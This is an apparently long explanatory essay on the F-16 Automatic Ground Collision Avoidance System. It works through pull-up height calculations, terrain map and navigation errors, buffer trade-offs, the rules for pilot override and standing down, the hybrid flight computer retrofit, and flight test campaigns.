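A simplified model gives a good idea of how early the fly-up has to start. Assume that the wings are already level and that the speed *V* and load factor *n* stay constant. Let *γ* be the dive angle below the horizontal and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The wings produce an acceleration of *ng* at right angles to the flight path, and gravity opposes it with *g* cos *γ*. The difference bends the path upward:

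*V × (rate at which the dive angle shrinks) = g(n − cos γ)*

Meanwhile, the aircraft loses height at a rate of *V* sin *γ*. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the height lost for each small reduction in dive angle:

*height lost per unit of angle = V² sin γ ÷ [g(n − cos γ)]*

Adding this up from the initial dive angle to level flight gives the total height lost, *h*:

*h = (V²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]*

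Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Because the speed is squared, an aircraft diving twice as fast at the same angle needs four times the height to pull out.

The rescue over Arizona in May 2016 provides a real case to compare. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) puts the aircraft 55 degrees nose down, with the recovery beginning at around 8,700 feet and 650 knots, or about 335 metres per second. For a 5 g pull, the formula gives:

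*h = (335²/9.81) × ln[(5 − 0.574)/(5 − 1)] ≈ 11,440 × 0.101 ≈ 1,160 metres*

That is about 3,800 feet. The aircraft also needs time to roll level and build up to 5 g, and in this dive it loses about another 270 metres, or 900 feet, for each second of delay. With one second allowed for both, the model predicts a total loss of about 4,700 feet and a lowest altitude of about 4,000 feet.

Vice's *Watch This F-16's Autopilot Save an Unconscious Pilot's Life* describes the aircraft falling from 17,000 feet to 5,000. If 5,000 feet was the lowest point, the recovery used about 3,700 feet, which is roughly what the model predicts for the pull alone and 1,000 feet less than it predicts with a one-second delay. The comparison cannot be much more precise, because 5,000 feet is evidently a round number and Vice puts the dive at 50 degrees, which lowers the model's total to about 4,050 feet.

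The model also ignores several features of a real recovery. The aircraft's speed changes, its load factor builds up gradually, and the roll and pull may overlap. The nose also points in a slightly different direction from the aircraft's travel. Constant speed is probably the least troublesome assumption. Suplisson also assumes it for automatic recoveries because they last less than ten seconds, and the pull in this example takes about eight.

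### The price of waiting and of pulling gently

To give the Arizona pilot two seconds to react, a warning would have to sound about 550 metres, or 1,800 feet, above the point where the automatic recovery has to begin. Pulling less hard raises the altitude needed for recovery by even more. The table uses the same model and dive, and leaves out the time spent rolling.

| Load factor | Height lost in the pull | Latest start compared with 5 g |
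|---|---|---|
| 3 g | 2,210 m (7,250 ft) | 3.8 seconds earlier |
| 4 g | 1,520 m (4,990 ft) | 1.3 seconds earlier |
| 5 g | 1,160 m (3,800 ft) | – |
| 9 g | 590 m (1,950 ft) | 2.1 seconds later |

A 3 g pull would have used about 3,450 feet more altitude than a 5 g pull. The real fly-up recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, so according to this model, a 3 g recovery from the same starting point would have ended in a crash.

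Designers of manual warnings have to allow for both the pilot's delay and a gentler pull. According to Aviation Today's *Terrain Avoidance When COTS Won't Do* (2005), the US Navy's ground proximity warning system allowed 1.2 seconds for the pilot to respond. It also assumed that the pilot would use only 80 percent of the available load factor, in case the pilot started late or did not pull to the limit. In a 5 g recovery from the Arizona dive, the first allowance would add about 330 metres to the altitude needed and the second about 360. Together they would bring the warning forward by 2.5 seconds, well outside the 1.5-second limit that F-16 pilots accepted for an automatic recovery.

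The F-16's Predictive Ground Collision Avoidance System, which also uses a terrain map but only warns the pilot, assumes the pilot will recover with a 4 g pull. In the Arizona dive, that assumption accounts for 1.3 of the 1.5 seconds, not counting any time for the pilot to react.

A delay can lower the bottom of the recovery by far more than the aircraft's current rate of descent suggests. Suplisson describes the 1995 incident in which Auto GCAS saved the AFTI/F-16 research aircraft. An undetected failure made the automatic bombing system start a 5 g barrel roll toward the ground from 500 feet. When the fly-up began, the aircraft was at 420 feet and about 460 knots, in a 13-degree dive with 115 degrees of bank. It bottomed out 290 feet above the ground. The pilot reacted half a second after the system, and analysis of the flight data showed that a recovery starting then would have descended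 to 185 feet below ground level.

The half second therefore made a difference of 475 feet. In a steady dive at that speed and angle, the aircraft would have lost less than 90 feet in the same time. The figure was higher because the bombing system was still rolling the aircraft toward inverted at 120 degrees per second while pulling 5 g, so the dive kept steepening and the aircraft had further to roll back. A simple formula based on speed and dive angle would have left out most of the danger. This is a good reason for the real system to predict the whole manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state every cycle.

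### Where the errors come from

The prediction is useful only if it is close to what the aircraft would do and the map is close to the real ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, which explains the open-source version of the software, lists four uncertainties that a safety buffer has to cover: the terrain data, the aircraft's measured position, the predicted recovery and the computers' response time.

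Errors in the terrain map were a serious problem for early designers. The older military data combined surveys from different decades, and Suplisson reports that neighbouring sections did not always match. NASA engineers found height errors of hundreds of feet in places, and occasionally more than a thousand. An error of that size could make the system miss a real hill or activate when it shouldn't.

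The F-16 system instead uses data from a radar survey that the space shuttle *Endeavour* flew in February 2000. The survey covered most of the world's land in under two weeks using a single method, so its data are much more consistent. The first release still had gaps, spikes and false pits, which the US mapping agency had to repair before the data were suitable for Auto GCAS. The radar often measured the tops of trees and buildings instead of the bare ground. This is a drawback for geologists, but it helps Auto GCAS because the aircraft must avoid trees and buildings too.

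The F-16's map is also limited by its resolution, because it stores one height about every 90 metres. On a 45-degree slope, the ground can rise by 90 metres between neighbouring points, and a narrow pinnacle or radio mast between them may not appear. A finer map would reduce this error but need more storage and take longer to search.

NASA made a different compromise for a small drone. Its engineers replaced the individual points with tilted flat tiles, which shrank a world map from about 400 gigabytes to about 170 megabytes, small enough for the smartphone that ran the system. They placed every tile above all the original height points it covered, so compression could make the ground appear too high but never lower than in the source data. This protects the aircraft but causes some unnecessary recoveries.

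Navigation errors matter most over steep ground. If the computer places the aircraft 50 metres to one side of its true position, it reads the wrong part of the map. This makes almost no difference over a plain, but produces a height error of 50 metres on a 45-degree slope. Scanning a wide area helps because the area is likely to include the true terrain. The FAA VAIL Project's software applies this idea more explicitly by drawing a circle around each point on the predicted path, sized according to the horizontal uncertainty, and using the highest ground within it.

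Predicting the recovery requires a model of the particular aircraft. Bombs and fuel tanks under the wings add weight and drag, which change how hard the aircraft can pull up and how quickly it slows. Thin air at high altitude reduces the lift available at a given speed. Wind shifts the aircraft's path over the ground, and a downdraught pushes it lower. The FAA VAIL Project's predictor takes weight, air density, and horizontal and vertical wind as inputs. Its developers recommend recording a series of real or simulated recoveries, fitting the model to some of them and checking it against the rest. A model that matches the recoveries it was fitted to could still fail on new ones.

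Small errors in the pull have large effects at high speed. If the Arizona aircraft had pulled 4.5 g instead of 5, it would have lost about 155 metres (roughly 500 feet) more altitude, according to the model. More frequent checks by the software would not have prevented this, because the shortfall would have appeared only after the pull began.

Computing delay is easier to limit. In the same dive, the aircraft loses about 75 feet during one computing cycle on the F-16. The buffer also has to include the time it takes to send the request to the flight controls.

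### What a buffer costs

The FAA VAIL Project puts the combined buffer at only a couple of hundred feet and considers it acceptable because most pilots would not deliberately fly that close to the ground. This is reasonable for civil flying. For a fighter, the cost of the same buffer depends heavily on the dive:

| Dive | Height lost per second | How much earlier a 200 ft buffer starts the fly-up |
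|---|---|---|
| 55 degrees at 650 knots | 900 ft | 0.2 seconds |
| 45 degrees at 400 knots | 480 ft | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 degrees at 400 knots | 117 ft | 1.7 seconds |

A fixed 200-foot buffer is too large for shallow attacks and may be too small for the steepest dives. In the 10-degree dive, it uses up more than the whole 1.5-second nuisance budget, so every fly-up would come too early for the pilots in the 1997 trials. Pilots would hardly notice the buffer in the steep dives, but in the steep, fast dive a small shortfall in load factor can increase the altitude lost by 500 feet.

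Fighter designers had evidence that much smaller clearances were possible. Suplisson writes that in flight tests between 1991 and 1993, the AFTI/F-16's automatic recovery kept the aircraft above floors set as low as 50 feet. Those flights covered only some of the speeds and manoeuvres an F-16 can fly, so they do not show that 50 feet would always be enough.

A larger buffer protects against larger errors but interrupts more pilots. To improve protection and also interrupt fewer pilots, engineers have to reduce the errors themselves, with a better map, more precise navigation or a more accurate model of the aircraft.

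### One escape in a valley

Because of the silhouette method, pilots in early canyon flight tests could not fly as low as they wanted without triggering a recovery. The fan included points on the canyon walls, and the software kept the highest point in each strip, so the profile showed high ground where the pilot had open air.

The engineers responded by having the software detect when a pilot was deliberately flying low. It then shrinks the scanned area to the narrowest shape the designers considered possible, which leaves out most of the canyon walls. Suplisson reports that this reduced nuisances but also reduced protection, probably because the fly-up may carry the aircraft over ground outside the scanned area if it drifts sideways or its estimated position is slightly wrong. The designers accepted this because staying out of the pilot's way ranks above preventing collisions.

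A narrower scan does not solve the problem in a curved valley, where the wall really is in the path of the fly-up. The F-16 system has only one escape maneuver, which always goes straight ahead and up. It has to act before the wall blocks that path, even if the pilot could easily turn away.

The Navy reduced this problem in the Terrain Awareness Warning System on its F/A-18s. The software predicts one recovery in which the pilot rolls level and pulls 5 g, and another in which the pilot pulls 5 g at the current bank angle. It warns the pilot only if neither would clear the terrain. A pilot turning along a valley therefore gets no warning if pulling 5 g in the turn would clear the terrain, even if rolling level and pulling up would hit the valley wall.

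Designers can extend the same rule to any number of escapes by making the system wait until the last one is about to fail. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) tested versions with three and five escapes on a Learjet flying against simulated terrain. It concluded that three were enough for an acceptable system if all of them included a climb. Under this rule, an additional escape can delay an intervention but never bring it forward, so it should reduce nuisances. But engineers must also model and verify each added manoeuvre, and if the model overestimates how well the manoeuvre avoids the terrain, the system may wait for an escape that does not work.

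NASA's 2012 drone tests showed that a choice of escape directions can prevent nuisance activations. The drone could climb straight ahead or turn left or right, and 50 of its 52 valid automatic recoveries were turns. With all three escapes available, the team recorded no nuisance activations. When the team disabled the turns, the drone had repeated, highly disruptive nuisance activations. The benefit would probably be smaller for an F-16, which can climb over obstacles that a small drone would have to go around.

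That climbing ability makes a single escape a defensible choice for a fighter. Suplisson considers the straight pull-up the best recovery over smooth terrain and an acceptable one over rough terrain. It is weak mainly in very low flight between hills. Saab uses the same basic manoeuvre on the Gripen, and when Suplisson wrote in 2015, the company was still looking for a method that would improve protection in very low flight without bringing back the nuisances.

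## Taking control, returning it and standing down on bad data

When the collision check finds that a recovery can't wait any longer, it sends a request to the *flight control coupler*, the software that turns it into roll and pull commands. For the next few seconds, the coupler has more authority over the aircraft than the pilot. The engineers therefore had to decide how the pilot could stop it, which computers to trust with it, and when it should not act.

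### From the cue to the release

*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a flight report on F-16.net, describes fly-ups from inside the F-16D that the American and Swedish team tested in 1998. About five seconds before a fly-up, two chevrons appeared on the head-up display, the glass in front of the pilot that shows flight data over the outside view. The chevrons moved toward each other, and when their points met, an X flashed and a voice called "Fly-up! Fly-up!" The production system also has to notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, according to Hobbs and colleagues. It uses the head-up display too, though the details may differ.

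The chevrons let an attentive pilot pull up first and avoid the fly-up. But the five-second cue comes much earlier than the 1.5 seconds that pilots accepted for the recovery, so it can distract them as the old warnings did. Before a run about 200 feet above the desert at more than 500 knots, the test pilot, Prosser, removed the chevrons from the display. He lost little protection because the recovery did not depend on him seeing them.

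The manoeuvre was violent. If the aircraft was partly upside down with its nose low, the coupler first pushed at minus 1 g to bring the nose toward the sky. It then rolled the aircraft at 180 degrees per second and began the 5 g pull after passing 90 degrees of bank, increasing the load factor by about 4 g per second. At those rates, rolling level from 110 degrees of bank takes about 0.6 seconds, and going from 1 g to 5 g takes one second.

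Skoog, who directed the tests, warned that pilots would bang their heads against the canopy, but he saw no need for gentle maneuvers in a system that acts only to prevent a crash. In one demonstration, the push threw a spare data cartridge through the cover of the map case and into the canopy. The production requirements forbid harm to the pilot, the aircraft or its components, but they are unlikely to prevent every bruise.

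The system starts a fly-up when the predicted *escape* would touch the terrain profile, and ends it when the aircraft's *own path* will clear the terrain. If it used the first test for both, it might return control almost immediately, because a fraction of a second into the pull, the predicted escape may clear the ground by a few feet while the aircraft is still diving. An unconscious pilot would not respond, the dive would continue, and the system would have to take over again. Hobbs and colleagues use the term *latched* for a design that avoids this by keeping the backup controller in control until a separate release condition is met.

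A diagram by Griffin and colleagues shows the collision check sending the coupler a "termination angle" along with the request, presumably the climb angle at which the fly-up can stop. The 1998 flights show that this angle has to vary with the terrain. The system released the aircraft at about 10 degrees nose-up over a flat dry lake, but kept pulling to 28 degrees on a run straight at a mountainside. In both cases, a voice told the pilot "You got it!" when the system returned control.

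The 1986 system held its altitude after the pull-up in case the pilot was still unconscious. The later design returns control as soon as the terrain is no longer a threat, and relies on the collision check to start another fly-up if the aircraft descends again. Speed is one limit on this approach, because the coupler commands pitch, roll and yaw but leaves the throttle to the pilot. The aircraft lost about 65 knots in the run at the mountain. The 1998 version called "Power! Power!" when the aircraft was too slow to climb properly, but an unconscious pilot could not have responded. Since G-LOC usually incapacitates a pilot for less than half a minute, one or two recoveries will often be enough.

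The Arizona student needed only one fly-up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the pilot regaining consciousness during it and adding g to the pull. The extra g may help explain why the aircraft lost less height than the simple 5 g model predicts.

### Overriding the fly-up

Pilots wanted final authority over the aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the automatic recovery at any time with the stick. Flight testing changed the team's mind. Skoog reported that the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet because of a 0.3-second override, and that even a slight input in the wrong direction could take it below its minimum altitude.

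The pilot is also quite likely to make a wrong input at that moment, because they may well be disoriented and try to roll toward what feels like level flight.

The team's solution in the 1998 version was to have the coupler ignore the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a fly-up but let the pilot pull harder, up to the aircraft's limit on angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pulling harder reduces the height lost, so there was little reason to prevent it. To cancel the fly-up, the pilot had to press a paddle switch at the base of the stick or push on the stick with 19 pounds of force.

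These rules also largely protect an unconscious pilot who is leaning on the stick. Sideways pressure has no effect, and backward pressure tightens the pull. A light forward push does not cancel the recovery, but a push of 19 pounds would. An adult's arm weighs roughly 10 pounds, or about 50 pounds in a 5 g pull. Most of that weight presses down toward the seat rather than forward on the stick, so accidental cancellation seems unlikely, but the 19-pound threshold alone does not rule it out.

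The 19-pound figure comes from the 1998 aircraft and the production value may differ, but the general arrangement seems to have stayed the same. Griffin and colleagues write that the later coupler must sometimes cancel the pilot's inputs, Lockheed Martin confirms that the pilot has an override, and the Arizona student was able to add g.

Hobbs and colleagues place the pilot's ability to interrupt a fly-up under "do no harm". If a false map reading starts a recovery beneath another aircraft, the pilot may be the only one who can see the danger. They place the off switch under "do not interfere", along with a choice between two levels of protection. The "norm" setting has buffers suited to most flying, and "min" shrinks them for very low flight so that a pilot who would otherwise switch the system off can keep some protection.

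Pilots can also start a fly-up themselves with the Pilot Activated Recovery System. On the 1998 aircraft, they did this by pulling the gun trigger, and the test team did so whenever a run became uncomfortable. According to Fighter Sweep, an aviation website, the system is useful because the F-16's high seat and frameless canopy leave the pilot with fewer visual references and make disorientation a greater threat.

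### Trusted and less trusted computers

Hobbs and Li describe the pilot as a "black box" and the Auto GCAS software as a "white box", meaning that engineers can inspect how the software works. They do not have to trust every part of it equally, because some parts can move the aircraft and others can only request a recovery.

Engineers divide flight control software into an *inner loop*, which keeps the aircraft stable and moves its control surfaces, and an *outer loop*, which commands the manoeuvres that the inner loop carries out. The coupler is in the outer loop, but it can command a full 5 g pull close to the ground, so a fault in the coupler could cause a crash within seconds. Griffin and colleagues therefore require it to run in redundant, flight-critical computers and to meet the design and testing standards for equipment on which safe flight depends.

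Terrain scanning and trajectory prediction need a large map and a lot of calculation. Griffin and colleagues allow designers to put these functions on ordinary avionics with no redundant copy. A single failed component could then send the coupler a request based on bad data.

Integrity monitors inside the flight control system check that the other components are working properly before allowing a recovery to go ahead. Hobbs and colleagues give two examples of software checks used in such systems. One looks for a missing "heartbeat", a regular signal from a component that is still working. The other tests whether incoming data fall within a reasonable range. For example, an altitude that jumps by 20,000 feet between two computing cycles would fail a sensible range check.

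This arrangement limits what a fault in the ordinary avionics can do. If the terrain software stops working, the aircraft loses its protection, but the pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without Auto GCAS. If the software sends a false request that the monitors fail to catch, the coupler flies a roll to wings level and a pull-up, which engineers have already tested. The terrain software cannot command arbitrary control-surface movements.

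Engineers can therefore concentrate the strictest verification on the coupler, the monitors and the computers they run on. They still have to test the terrain software, because a false request at the wrong moment is dangerous and a missed one can be fatal. But they do not have to verify it to the standard for software that moves the control surfaces, or install several copies of the computer that holds the map.

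The system is vulnerable to data that are wrong but believable. A nonexistent 300-foot hill would pass a check for reasonable heights, and the computer reporting it would still send a normal heartbeat signal. A monitor can catch such an error only by comparing the map with an independent source. The 1998 aircraft had one, a radar altimeter, which it used to match the contours of the ground beneath it against the stored terrain. That comparison confirms the aircraft's position over ground it is already crossing, but is less useful for detecting a false hill two miles ahead.

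*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes a different ground collision avoidance system that also spreads the work across several computers. It uses the mission, flight control, navigation and engine systems, so only some of the overall requirements apply to the flight control software. The collision avoidance system may intervene only when it meets predefined, certified criteria, and certain pilot actions or safety conditions prevent it from doing so.

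### When the system stands down

Because "do no harm" ranks above protection, there are conditions in which the coupler will not start a fly-up. Hobbs and colleagues publish generalised versions of the F-16 requirements and mostly omit the reasons, which are fairly easy to infer.

| Condition | Likely danger of a fly-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A subsystem that supports Auto GCAS has failed | The aircraft could manoeuvre in the wrong direction | Hobbs and colleagues |
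| Aerial refuelling | The aircraft could hit the tanker | Hobbs and colleagues |
| Angle of attack too high | A harder pull could stall the wing and cause loss of control | Hobbs and colleagues |
| Speed too low | The wings may not produce enough lift to complete the recovery | Hobbs and colleagues |
| Landing gear down | A sudden roll and pull could upset a slow aircraft near the runway | Griffin and colleagues |
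| Alternate flaps selected (1998 version) | The extended flaps could make the predicted path wrong | *Ground Collision Avoidance System* |

The first condition includes navigation failures. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed inertial navigation system, which could give a false attitude reading and so turn a fly-up into a dive.

The system can lose a sensor without standing down if it has another source for the same information. When the 1998 aircraft flew upside down, its radar altimeter could no longer measure the height above the ground, so the software used altitude from the inertial system instead.

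The published requirements are less clear about missing terrain data. They call for a map with enough resolution and accuracy for safe, nuisance-free operation, but do not list an absent map as a separate condition. It would presumably count as a failed supporting subsystem, since the collision check would have nothing to compare the predicted path with.

Landing is the only condition in the table that Hobbs and colleagues place under "do not interfere" instead of "do no harm". The 1998 system switched to standby when the pilot lowered the gear handle and became active again when the gear came up. The production system also goes to standby with the gear down.

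Several air forces also asked for protection during landing. Griffin and colleagues report that most past accidents with the gear down involved a failure to stay on the proper glide path, the sloping descent to the runway. To prevent these accidents, the system would have to recognise that the aircraft was badly aligned and fly it around for another attempt. A study found this difficult to integrate and likely to cause nuisance recoveries. The engineers instead proposed an automatic landing aid, with options ranging from cues on the head-up display to a fully automatic landing. The aid would guide the aircraft throughout the approach, so it would not have to detect at the last moment whether the pilot was making a mistake.

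Standing down is risky because the pilot may be relying on protection that is no longer there. The requirements reduce this risk by making the system alert the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for a recovery and leave the failed state once the fault has gone.

### Adding the coupler to an analog F-16

The older F-16s were the hardest test of this division between trusted and less trusted parts, because their flight control computers had no software. Griffin and colleagues counted about 1,400 of these aircraft in 2012, roughly 400 in the US Air Force and 1,000 in foreign service. Each had an analog computer with four redundant branches, whose circuits filtered, combined and amplified the signals from the pilot's controls and the aircraft's sensors.

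Engineers could not send the fly-up through the existing autopilot. On these aircraft, the autopilot sat outside the flight control computer, which limited how strongly it could manoeuvre. The team considered redesigning the computer's analog circuits, but this would have been complex and required extensive repeat testing in simulators and in flight to recertify the computer. Replacing the computer with a modern digital one would have cost far more than the programme could spend on an old aircraft.

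The team noticed that each of the four branches had five circuit cards and one empty slot. To create the *hybrid flight control computer*, they put a digital processor card in each empty slot and connected the four cards so that they could manage failures among themselves. The new cards held the coupler and the integrity monitors, and received requests from the avionics over the aircraft's data network.

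The main design choice was where to put the new commands. The coupler adds them to the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals before those signals reach the analog circuits:

*command entering the analog circuits = pilot's input + coupler's command*

This also lets the coupler cancel the pilot's input. Suppose a slumped pilot's hand on the stick is commanding a roll of 20 degrees per second to the left, and the fly-up requires 180 degrees per second to the right. The coupler has to add a command of 200 degrees per second to the right. The analog circuits receive only the sum and process it as they would a command from the pilot.

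Because all the new commands enter upstream, the engineers did not have to change the analog cards that stabilise the aircraft and move its control surfaces. Griffin and colleagues write that this avoided the extensive recertification that changing those cards would have required. Certification could focus on the digital cards, their software and their connection to the analog cards. Any limits the analog circuits place on a pilot's command should also apply to the coupler's, since both arrive as one signal.

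The saving was partial, because the team still had to redesign the motherboard, change components in the power supplies and add two connectors. The modified computer then had to pass tests for electromagnetic interference, vibration, temperature and altitude. The digital cards could now also add a large false command to the pilot's own, so they needed redundancy as much as the original circuits did.

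By late 2012 the team had modified two computers, one for environmental tests and one for a flight simulator. In *Collision avoidance technology expands to F-16 aircraft*, Woodard (2013) presented the hybrid computer as the way to bring the technology to F-16s without digital flight controls. The 416th Flight Test Squadron was still working on it in 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin later reported that flight tests on the Air National Guard's Block 30 aircraft were complete and that it expected the system to enter service on them in 2020.

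The schedule slipped, and on 18 August 2022 the Air Force awarded BAE Systems, the original maker of the analog computer, a contract to modify and qualify as many as 750 of the computers, according to a government notice reproduced in HigherGov's *F-16 Hybrid Flight Control Computer (HFLCC)* (2020). The original design principle still applies, since under the notice the digital upgrade "must not change legacy capabilities or interfaces".

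The notice says the computers are for the US Air Force's older F-16s. *BAE Systems to upgrade Taiwan F-16 flight-control computer avionics* (Keller, 2022) instead describes a $92 million order for Taiwan, with the same maximum of 750 computers and work due to finish by June 2027. That maximum is well above the 400 American aircraft that Griffin and colleagues counted, so the contract probably allowed for both countries' aircraft.

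Delay matters more for an old aircraft than for a new one. Griffin and colleagues calculated that a modified fleet would have to keep flying for 2.5 to 5.5 years, depending on its size, to recover the cost. Each year of development leaves fewer years for the system to prevent crashes.

Taiwan was still waiting for Auto GCAS in autumn 2026. According to the Liberty Times (自由時報) report *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), the defence ministry approved the system for Taiwan's upgraded F-16s in 2019. The aircraft first needed the hybrid computer, whose development delayed completion from 2026 to 2028. After one of the F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's air force wrote to ask the US Air Force chief of staff to speed up the work. That July, the United States released new flight control software for joint testing and began shipping modification kits. Taiwan now plans to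 finish the installation by the end of 2028.

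## Testing protection and interference in flight and by analysis

The Auto GCAS teams flew dives at terrain, where the system had to recover the aircraft, and ordinary tactical flying such as low-level routes, bombing runs and air combat, where it had to do nothing. They needed both kinds of test because a system that pulled up at every descent would score perfectly on the dives, and one that never pulled up would score perfectly on the tactical flying.

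### Aiming at mountains in 1998

The American and Swedish team set out to show that the system could greatly reduce crashes from disorientation, loss of awareness, G-LOC and wheels-up landings, and to find any point at which it interfered with standard missions. *Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres. GPS Daily's *NASA-Pioneered Automatic Ground-Collision Avoidance System Operational* (2014) reports 49 flights and more than 556 manoeuvres, but for 1997 and 1998 together, so the other 20 flights probably came before the team moved to the F-16D.

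Diving at a mountain is a dangerous way to find out that the software is wrong. Before each run, the crew set a minimum height above the terrain, and the software treated this floor as the ground. With a floor of 6,000 feet, a late fly-up would have hurt nobody, but the engineers could still measure how far above or below the floor the aircraft bottomed out. Prosser's one-hour demonstration flight included these runs:

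| Run | Floor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on night-vision goggles lets the nose drop from a 90-degree bank | 500 ft | Recovered; climbing about 600 ft above a dry lake when the system released control |
| Wings level at a mountain, 465 knots | 700 ft | Recovered; 1,040 ft above the mountain at release |
| 30-degree dive at the mountainside | 2,000 ft | Fly-up began at 2,750 ft and pulled 5.3 g |
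| G-LOC: unattended dive reaching 55 degrees and 530 knots | 6,000 ft | Bottomed out 280 ft above the floor |
| Low-level route through hills at 520 to 560 knots | 50 ft | No nuisance fly-ups |
| Desert at 100 to 150 ft, then straight at a butte | 50 ft | No nuisance fly-ups over the desert; recovered at the butte |

In the G-LOC run, the aircraft was descending at about 730 feet per second when the fly-up began. It cleared the floor by 280 feet, so the system acted roughly 0.4 seconds before the last possible moment, well within the 1.5 seconds that pilots would accept.

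The run at the butte tested both protection and interference with a 50-foot floor. Most other runs did not test both with the same floor. A system that passes its dive tests with a 2,000-foot floor and its low-flying tests with a 50-foot floor may have no single setting that prevents collisions without interfering with low flying. The team lowered the floors during the campaign, but no pilot would fly the 30-degree dive at the mountain with a floor below 100 feet.

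Engineers in a mobile control room watched each run by radio link and called an abort if the aircraft strayed outside preset limits. For a simulated blackout in a steep dive, the aircraft could deviate from the plan by up to 10 degrees of dive angle, 20 degrees of bank and 50 knots. Prosser also tried to re-create a crash in which the pilot looked back to watch a bomb hit and let the nose drop. The dive steepened to 28 degrees instead of the planned 20, the control room called an abort, and Prosser triggered the recovery by hand about a second early. Other air traffic prevented a second attempt, so the run did not show whether the system would have saved that pilot.

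The tests exposed a few problems besides the height pilots lost by overriding the fly-up. The processors struggled as the aircraft approached 800 knots, and Skoog wanted faster ones and possibly an alternative source of navigation data. The test aircraft had an old airframe with newer avionics, and its structural limits ruled out some manoeuvres. *Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes the design as about 95 percent ready, but that figure is a visiting journalist's impression rather than a measurement.

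### The campaign that ended in 2010

Skoog's test plan for the next campaign was broader. The team would measure the errors from navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot separately, and check that pilots could physically tolerate the recovery. They would also fly across most of the F-16's operating range, from 200 knots to maximum speed, in dives of up to 90 degrees, upright and inverted, with different loads under the wings.

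The plan alternated dives with nuisance tests. The team would start with high-margin dives over smooth ground and mountains, followed by a structured set of nuisance tests. It would then repeat the dives lower and fly less scripted nuisance tests. Once the aircraft had the production flight controls and some new features, the team would recheck what already worked and finish by assessing ordinary operations.

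Engineers simulated every dive before it was flown. The first runs left at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, and the team then reduced this to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping early if the crew became uncomfortable. On a typical run at Warlock Peak, the pilot flew over a marked starting point, set up the dive, confirmed that the system was active and waited while the control room counted down. If the controllers called an abort, the pilot pulled the gun trigger to start a recovery.

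Burns later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the designers set the system to act when the pilot has between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left to react. The planned dives stopped at 1.5 seconds, so they left the crew at least 0.7 seconds more than a pilot in service would have. The team relied on simulation to get from the tested margin to the operational one, and deliberately collected flight data in conditions where the simulation was poor.

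The campaign took 103 flights. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports more than 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, while Shapiro gives 1,670 recoveries. Fabara counts more than 2,000, perhaps by including recoveries that pilots started themselves. The last flight tested protection with typical F-16 mishap profiles and interference with low flying between Edwards, Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada. Charles Canney, a Lockheed Martin engineer in the aircraft, saw dirt coming up off the desert floor and recorded no nuisance activations.

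Shapiro writes that the 1,670 fly-ups took place "without a single failure", which presumably means that the aircraft recovered as intended whenever a fly-up started. This is good evidence that the recovery manoeuvre works, but weaker evidence that the system always starts one when it should, because a crew that aborts a run takes over before anyone can see whether the system would have started a fly-up. The count also does not measure interference, since a needless fly-up would not count as a failure if the aircraft recovered as intended.

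### Changes before fielding, and the nuisances that remained

Between 2010 and late 2012, engineers adjusted the trajectory predictions, the automatic recoveries, the altitude buffers and the pilot's controls and displays. Peterson told Fabara that these were minor changes meant to widen protection and reduce nuisances. A more accurate prediction can serve both aims because it allows a smaller buffer.

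Squadron pilots therefore received software slightly different from the version that made the 1,670 recoveries, though the 416th Flight Test Squadron had flight-tested the squadrons' version first.

The best public figure on interference comes from a pilot in the 422nd test squadron, which tries out new equipment for the fleet. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) quotes the pilot as counting three nuisance fly-ups in 1,000 hours of the squadron's flying. The pilot also described a fly-up during a strafing run, caused by ground beyond the target that rose into the path of the straight-ahead recovery. The programme received many complaints about strafing soon after fielding, which the pilot attributed to attacks flown too slow and shallow, or too fast and steep. On a slow pass, the wings cannot generate as much g, so the recovery has to start earlier.

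Three nuisance fly-ups in 1,000 hours is a low rate for one pilot, but it adds up across a fleet. Griffin and colleagues assumed 300 flying hours per aircraft per year in their cost estimate for the older F-16s. If the 640 newer aircraft flew as much, they would have nearly 600 nuisance fly-ups a year, compared with fewer than three F-16 CFIT mishaps a year before the system existed. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on only three events, and the yearly total could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 1,700. Test pilots may also fly closer to the limits than most pilots do.

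At the same rate, the 141 hours of the earlier campaign would have produced an average of 0.4 nuisance fly-ups, with about a two-in-three chance of none. A test campaign could therefore record no nuisance fly-ups even if the system would cause hundreds a year in service.

### Replaying past crashes

The dives came largely from the F-16's accident record. Skoog told Cragg that the team studied the record with the Air Force Safety Center to work out which mishaps the system could prevent, and based the test programme on that record. To replay an accident in flight, the pilot re-creates the situation that led to the crash and then makes no attempt to recover. For the night-vision case, Prosser rolled into a partly inverted 5 g turn, came back to 90 degrees of bank and relaxed his grip on the stick, as a pilot might if he believed the wings were level. The nose fell toward the lake bed until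 the system acted.

The best-known estimate of the system's value also comes from the accident record. When the 1998 flights began, FlightGlobal reported that the system could eliminate 95 percent of military CFIT accidents. The 98 percent figure comes from the evaluation that Skoog dated to 1998, before both the 2009–2010 flights and the software that entered service. *Symposium presents case study in saving lives* (Mayer, August 2010) gave a 98 percent reduction in mishaps as the technology's aim. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* now states that the system "can prevent" 98 percent of CFIT fatalities. An estimate about past mishaps has become a claim about future deaths, although mishaps and deaths are different quantities and the software has changed.

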